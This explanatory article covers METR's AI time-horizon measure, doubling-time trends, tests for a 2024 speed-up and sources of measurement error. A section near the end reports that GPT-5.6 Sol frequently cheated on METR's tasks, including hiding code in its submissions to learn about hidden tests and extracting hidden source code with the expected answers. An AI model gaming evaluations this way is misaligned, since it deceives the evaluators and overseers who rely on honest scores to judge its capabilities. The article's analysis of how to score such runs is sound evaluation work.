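# What makes AI capability trends steeper or flatter, and how the slope changes forecasts

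## What is a time horizon, and what does the slope of its trend measure?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. It found that the time horizons of the best AI models had grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and its chart of that growth has become one of the main pieces of evidence in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

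Until then, researchers mostly tracked AI progress with test scores, as The Indian Express recounted in *How do you measure an AI boom?* Test scores make poor trends because a model that scores 90% on an exam may still be unable to do an hour of useful work, and because scores no longer separate the best models once they get near full marks. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than write a few words, on the same scale as current models that work through software projects of many hours.

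The slope of the trend, plotted on a logarithmic scale, is how many times the time horizon doubles per year. Forecasting when AI systems will manage a month of software work requires a current horizon and a slope, and the further off the target is, the more the forecast depends on the slope. The slope may change, because it depends on how fast developers add computing power, how they train their models, how much data and feedback they can find, and perhaps how much of the research AI systems take over.

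### How METR builds a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes about an hour, is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. A program scores every task.

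METR first timed people doing the tasks. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, did most of the longer tasks and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the shortest ones. The study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. METR estimated the length of tasks for which it had no usable human times.

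AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results. Each model attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six in later ones). METR scores each run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

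METR has changed its task suite twice since the first version, TH1. In January 2026 it moved to TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. TH2 followed in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

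With the runs in hand, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success. More generally, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon at success rate q as the human time at which the model's success curve equals q.

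Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. This fits the data fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues compared their models' average success rate with the logarithm of human time, a straight line accounted for about 83% of the variation.

The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15, and those two numbers determine the whole curve. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so the odds quadruple when the task length is halved twice, from about an hour to 15 minutes. Each halving of the task length therefore doubles the model's odds of success (β is about 0.7).

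| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The values at 15 minutes and one hour are published, slightly rounded, and the rest follow from them. On this curve, a model with a one-hour horizon still solves about one in nine tasks that take eight hours and fails one in five that take 15 minutes.

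Estimating a model's time horizon well requires both tasks it solves and tasks it fails. When the hard tasks run out, the estimate becomes less precise and statistical choices matter more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

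### The trend and its slope

To get a trend, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. That amounts to the formula

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time, the time in which the horizon doubles. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. With D in months, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of 2^(12/D).

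| Doubling time | Slope (doublings per year) | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10× | about 100 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3× | about 11 hours |
| 12 months | 1 | 2× | 4 hours |

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, describes the change as growth of about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024.

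The formula also distinguishes three kinds of change. A one-off gain, such as a better scaffold that doubles every model's horizon, raises the line without changing its slope, so every later milestone arrives one doubling time sooner. A steeper slope means a shorter doubling time, D, so the gap to the old line widens every month. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the line bends upwards. With only a handful of leading models a year and wide error bars on each, these changes can look alike for quite a while.

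The slope is more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in it because the errors in different models' horizons are correlated. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon. The choice of which people to time has a similar effect. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Timing maintainers throughout could therefore have made every horizon much shorter, but shortening them all by the same factor lowers h₀ without changing D. This holds only if the error is the same for early and late models. The choice of success rate also made little difference to the slope. In the data to early 2025, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled every 213 days, compared with 212 days for the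 50% horizons.

The method does not force the growth to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, which it adds only when it draws the chart. But the slope measures growth in the time tasks take humans, and multiplying that time by the same factor need not add the same difficulty for an AI. In Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

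### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models running inside a scaffold) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's running time doesn't enter the calculation, so a day-long run that fails counts as a failure.

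Combining many short, independent problems doesn't make a long task either. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

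A time horizon measures performance on a particular set of tasks, not on all work of a given length. The tasks behind the TH1 and TH1.1 figures come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and a definite right answer. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. Even within the suite, a task's length only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

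Results on real projects vary at least as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

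### A second yardstick: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Like the time horizon, the index grew out of item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Unlike METR, which ties difficulty to human time, Epoch ties it to nothing outside the tests, so an ECI score does not by itself translate into hours of work. As Nguyen and Fithian note, this approach lets Epoch pool many benchmarks but makes the score harder to interpret.

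A straight line on a chart of the ECI can describe the same progress as a straight line on METR's chart, even though the ECI's vertical axis is linear and METR's is logarithmic. In METR's curve, success depends on the difference between log h and log t, so log h represents the model's ability and log t the task's difficulty. Ability in an item-response model is already on a logarithmic scale, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor.

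Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb for converting between the two: among the models in METR's sample, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Put into the trend formula, that gives

ECI(t) = constant + 5 × t/D

which is a straight line. A horizon that doubles every four months corresponds to 15 ECI points a year, and one that doubles every seven months to between 8 and 9. A steady climb in the ECI is therefore what exponential growth in horizons should look like, and a steeper slope would appear as more points per year.

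Forecasters also use the conversion to estimate horizons for models that are too capable for METR's older tasks to measure. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied it to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Naam objects that the conversion gives horizons, at 80% success, 33 times as long as the roughly 16 minutes he derives from OpenAI's data on its own research. He accepts that specialists may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain only part of the gap. The five-point rule is based on the models METR has measured, and nobody has checked it far beyond them.

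### Training and compute

Most explanations of a change in the slope concern how developers train and run their models. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. RL is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Newsroom America credits RL with gains in coding and mathematics, and contrasts these with work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear. METR's older tasks are clearly verifiable, since they are scored automatically.

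Training compute is the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers also use experimental compute to test ideas in research runs before the final training run. A trained model uses inference compute while it works on a task, and it uses more when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. METR limits how much text a model may process and how much time it may take in each run, so every published horizon was measured under a particular limit on inference compute.

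Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the old method did with 3 × 10²⁵, the new run's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against the old method. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If a developer used four times as much training compute in a year and its algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would grow twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings: 2 from the extra compute and 1.6 from the better algorithms.

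## Has the slope changed, and when?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that models released from 2024 on seemed to be improving faster than the seven-month trend, with a doubling every three to five months, but they had data on only six models. Later data mostly support this finding, with progress speeding up during 2024 on most measures. The date of the change is less certain, and the evidence on whether the slope steepened again in 2026 is mixed.

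### The published doubling times

Through 2025, the horizons METR measured for new models stayed consistent with the old trend. In January 2026, METR published doubling times alongside TH1.1, for three starting dates on both task suites. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Doublings per year on TH1.1 |
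|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

The figures since 2019 match partly because METR carried over the TH1 results for the three oldest, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of rerunning those models on the new tasks.

The doubling time gets shorter on both suites as the starting date moves later. The speed-up therefore doesn't depend on the new tasks, although they made it look larger by shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

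A trend that starts in 2024 has a different problem. It starts from a low point after a slow year, so it includes the later catch-up as part of the normal rate. According to Lee's summary of METR's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks of about four minutes. Progress then nearly stopped. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about five minutes on TH1.1. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes.

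The slope is still steep without the catch-up. From o1 in December 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 320. That is three doublings in just under a year, or about one every four months. This estimate uses only two models, each with a wide error bar, but it suggests that the 89-day doubling time is somewhat too short and that the seven-month one no longer describes recent models.

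Short stretches of the chart can make the trend look steeper or flatter than it is. On TH1, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) had one of 173 minutes, which is a doubling every eight months. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, had a horizon of 289 minutes, which shortened the doubling time measured from o3 to four and a half months. Someone who looked at the chart between the two November releases could reasonably have concluded that the old trend was back.

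### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues updated the series on 20 November 2026, using public models, and found that horizons were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology outlet The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months, and for the claim that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

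A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between TH1.1's 89 days since 2024 and its 131 days since 2023. Changing the starting date alone moves TH1.1's estimate by 42 days, and the new figure is only about 21 days from either estimate, so the update is weak evidence for any further change in the slope during 2026, up or down. METR's original plot showed a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America gives it as four, which is closer to what METR's later data showed and would make 3.6 months look like only a modest speed-up.

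The working week also allows a rough test of the older trend lines, because none of them used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it in September 2026, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, each line gives a prediction:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | about 14 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | about 24 hours |
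| 89 days (since 2024) | about 49 hours |

A 40-hour working week is well above what the long-run line predicts and somewhat below what the fastest line predicts. This is a weak test, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value was near the top of that range, even the long-run line would have reached 33 hours by September.

Forecasts also proved too low. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecast allowed for a possible speed-up, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that February with an estimated 12 hours, already more than half of what the long-run trend implied for December.

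### Testing for a break

Comparing doubling times from different starting dates can't establish that a trend has a break in it, because an analyst can always find a date after which growth looks faster. The usual test fits several shapes to the same data and compares them. One shape is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon. Another is two straight lines joined at a break:

log₂ h = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

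τ is the date of the break. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterward. A third shape is a curve, log₂ h = a + b·t + c·t², whose slope rises steadily with no break.

The two joined lines can never fit worse than the single line, because setting c to zero turns them into one. So the comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a penalty for each fitted parameter:

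BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. A lower score is better. The joined lines have two extra parameters, c and τ. With 15 models, they score better than the single line on BIC only if they cut the RSS by about 30%. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a smaller penalty for extra parameters, so a cut of about 23% is enough.

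Independent analysts have run both tests on METR's horizons and posted the results on public forums. On BIC, two joined lines beat one, and that result mostly held across thousands of reruns that each dropped a random fifth of the models. On AIC, the joined lines scored best, followed by the curve and then the single line. The best break dates were March 2024 for the 50% horizons and April 2024 for the 80% horizons.

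The break date also moves when models are dropped. Across the repeated fits, the middle half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024. Hardly any came later than mid-May, but about one in twenty came at the beginning of 2023 or before. These percentages reflect how much the result depends on particular models, not the error in each model's horizon, so the real uncertainty is wider. Both scores also treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching every possible date for the best one gives the fit more freedom than that, which slightly biases the test towards finding a break.

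### Epoch's four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up on four measures and judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted models it hadn't yet seen. The measures were:

- the ECI, Epoch's own index, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022
- METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1, on a logarithmic scale
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
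- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the score and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | It stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | It changes once, and the level can jump too |
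| Joined lines | One line, or two with a single break | It may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | It rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

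Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch compared the curves on METR's horizons by fitting each one to models released up to January 2024 and measuring its prediction error on models from the following six months. It then added one more model, refitted, and repeated this until the data ran out. This resembles real forecasting, and a curve that overfits past data will predict later models poorly. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which accounts for the possibility that companies released models more often, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

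The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best.

Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for WeirdML's restrictive setting. But it also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less, or not at all.

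Epoch's result seems to conflict with the forum analyses on the date. A break in March or April 2024 comes about half a year before o1-preview. Some of the gap may come from the shape of the fit, because two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. If the horizon jumps by J doublings and the slope rises from b₁ to b₂ at the same moment, the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one J/(b₂ − b₁) years before the real change. Suppose reasoning models brought a one-off gain of one doubling and raised the slope from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.4. The joined lines would then meet in February 2024, about seven months before the real change.

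This can't be the full explanation, because several models without that kind of reasoning already fall on the faster line. Epoch calls the split imperfect because, within a few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. The data support a change at some point in 2024 but are too sparse to separate causes that arrived so close together.

The data are also too sparse to show whether the slope changed once or is still rising. On each of the three measures, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. METR also compared curves, using models released up to March 2025, and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, but most of the period of fast growth came after that comparison. METR sees no reason yet to fit an S-shaped curve that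 levels off, because growth hasn't slowed, and a fit to the early part alone could put the ceiling almost anywhere.

### Is the agreement between measures independent?

Epoch's ECI has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, up from about 8. The rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year in Epoch's figures from September 2026. At five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 4.3 months, and 8 points a year to one every seven or eight months. Both are close to METR's doubling times for the same periods.

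The match is less reassuring if both measures share a flaw. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI and in time horizons may come from a shared measurement artefact, because benchmarks are not independent of the models they test. For example, if companies began in 2024 to train much harder on tasks that a program can score, both measures would steepen, and their agreement would be weak evidence about other work. Epoch's WeirdML result is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with a real speed-up confined to heavily trained skills.

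The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a separate series for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated a doubling time of eight months, later revised that to 4.7 months, and then found that new models were above both trend lines. The series is useful as a check because its tasks differ from METR's software projects, but in cybersecurity a program can often confirm success.

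### What happened in 2026

The two broad public series both show the steep rate of 2024 and 2025 continuing through 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and the ECI's equivalent of 4.3 months are close, given the errors in both, and neither series shows a return to seven months.

The disagreement grew sharper in the spring. In April, Lee thought METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the recent acceleration was real. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and many readers took it as a sign that progress had jumped again. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI. He also noted that the widely shared chart required only 50% success. Horizons at 80% success had grown quickly too, though. Naam gives Mythos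 about four hours at 80%, up from around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or four doublings in about 14 months.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that once Anthropic's internal models are included, the trend no longer fits a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. He grants that public models alone could fit that pattern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this is one company's record, and a company that was catching up with its rivals could speed up without the best available models improving any faster.

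Naam, by contrast, argues that the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. OpenAI's published success rates partly support this. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

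METR's success curve can convert those percentages into approximate horizons if we take the middle of each range as the task length. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than the public series. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

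The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those the percentages were measured on. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents have got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's tasks, both horizons have the same slope, but the 2026 trend on OpenAI's own work would then be steep for someone who can accept failure half the time and almost flat for someone who needs an 80% success rate.

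## Could the change come from the way horizons are measured?

Measurement errors could explain part of the speed-up, but only if they grow over time or with task length, because a constant error doesn't change the slope. To explain all of it, the errors would have to be large and keep growing.

The measured horizon is the true one times an error factor, so on a logarithmic scale the two add:

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂(error factor)

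The measured slope, in doublings per year, is therefore the true slope plus the rate at which the error grows. If horizons had really kept doubling every seven months while the measured doubling time was 3.6 months, the error would have had to grow by 1.6 doublings a year, roughly tripling each year. Between the start of 2024 and November 2026, it would have grown about 25-fold.

An error that depends on task length can also make the trend look steeper. Suppose the recorded length of a task, in hours, is its true length raised to some power. The measured slope is then the true slope multiplied by that power, so a power of about 1.9 would shorten the measured doubling time from seven months to 3.6. One-hour tasks would still be recorded correctly, but a task recorded as 40 hours would actually take a person less than seven.

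### Too few long tasks

Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and the hardest take about 30. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models failed few of the suite's tasks. METR treats horizons above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

A single task can then make a big difference. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours at the time, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it to eight hours or 20. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had the same problem a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon an upper bound of more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', so its record 50% horizon came from the longer tasks,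 where METR had the least data.

A noisy result at the end of a trend affects the slope more than one in the middle, but the uncertainty here is too small to restore the old doubling time of seven months. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February 2026, horizons doubled every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were five hours, the lower bound of METR's interval, the doubling time would be 4.8 months. A seven-month doubling time would require a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, about half of that lower bound.

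The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 matters even less. Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. If the correction had lowered every recent model's horizon by the full 20% and left older models' horizons unchanged, a doubling time of 3.6 months measured over two years would have become 3.8 months.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR (2026) found that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks. Its move from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 raised the slope since 2023 by about 0.6 doublings a year, roughly a third of the 1.6 that measurement error would have to account for.

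### Human times that nobody measured

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer. The other times are estimates, and errors in them can change the slope. If the estimates are too long, they inflate recent models' horizons but have little effect on those of early models, which failed almost all of these tasks.

If the estimates are all twice as long as they should be, and this halves Opus 4.6's horizon, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.4 months instead of 3.4. The estimates would have to be 4.5 times too long to restore the seven-month trend. Once all the leading models have horizons in this range, a fixed twofold error stops affecting the slope.

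Measured times can be biased too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and on long tasks the slowest people are probably the most likely to give up. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and make the slope look flatter.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Such a sample could distort the slope if the kind of person changes with the length of the task. This happened in the original study, where METR's staff timed the shortest tasks and outside professionals did most of the longer ones. If the staff were unusually quick, the recorded step from seconds to minutes is too large. Models made that step before 2024, so correcting it would flatten the older trend and make the later speed-up look bigger.

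A more basic objection is that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls the graph's premise flawed, though he praises the care that went into the tasks. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took people 23 hours 37 minutes on average and has a 3,000-word specification. A person may spend much of that time reading and working through special cases, which a model can do quickly. If such work makes up a larger share of longer tasks, horizons will grow faster than the underlying ability. However, Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis suggests the opposite, because the tenfold step in task length from 30 minutes to five hours was harder for models than the one before it.

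Better measurements of how long tasks take humans would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers who would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

TH2 fixes the shortage of tasks long enough for strong models to fail. The slope stayed steep on the new suite, so the shortage probably wasn't what made it steep before. But the title of the post in which Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 ends "and are getting harder to measure", and Newsroom America describes the added tasks' human times as estimates. The trend depends more on the accuracy of those estimates as tasks get longer.

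### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release and could not settle on one horizon because Sol cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

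METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it scored cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes. The table shows what each value would mean for the trend since o1.

| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | Doublings since o1 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 4.1 | about 4.5 months |
| 71 hours | 6.7 | about 2.7 months |
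| 270 hours | 8.7 | about 2.1 months |

Even the lowest value gives a much steeper trend than a seven-month doubling time, so the speed-up since 2024 doesn't depend on giving models credit for cheating. But whether the slope steepened again in 2026 does depend on it. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, but with a horizon of 270 hours it would be more than four doublings ahead.

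Scoring all cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If newer models cheat more, this rule makes the trend too flat, while any cheating that METR misses makes it too steep. METR also thinks the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often models cheat. Adding longer tasks, as TH2 does, doesn't solve these problems.

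### Training on similar tasks

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* raises the possibility that the faster trend is an artefact of coding tasks, because AI companies concentrate on coding. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but developers can still train on thousands of similar tasks. If they do, the horizons would be correct for METR's suite but too long for most other work.

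If developers train harder every year on tasks like those in METR's suite, the gap between time horizons on the suite and on other work widens, and the trend is steeper on the suite than elsewhere. If the effort levels off, the gap may settle at a constant factor, which would leave the two slopes equal.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, which rules out most questions of judgement. The models don't have to work with or compete against other agents, few tasks require them to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake.

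These differences probably matter more as tasks get longer. Many real one-hour jobs are self-contained, but a month-long project usually requires coordinating with colleagues and adjusting to changing goals. A month-long task without these demands may be much easier than a real month of work. For this reason, Lee expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what they care about to grow. This kind of error would steepen the slope, and measuring the human times more carefully would not remove it.

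### What happens on real work

Data from inside AI companies avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but they are harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, without automatic tests, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, without timing people on them.

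Success rates generally rose, but over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November update reports how often agents completed tasks on their own, which is closer to what METR measures.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, which includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes in a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 times as long as Naam's for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google DeepMind.

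A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed that size, real work would follow the benchmark trend about 18 months behind, with the same slope. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters more for forecasts. That claim rests on OpenAI's data alone, because Google's chart covers only one period.

Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's results. One difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

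A changing mix of tasks can hide real progress. Suppose half the tasks of a given length are easy and half are hard, and agents succeed at 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. Later they succeed at 70% and 30%, but researchers now trust them with harder work, so 80% of the tasks are hard. The overall success rate falls to 38%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds.

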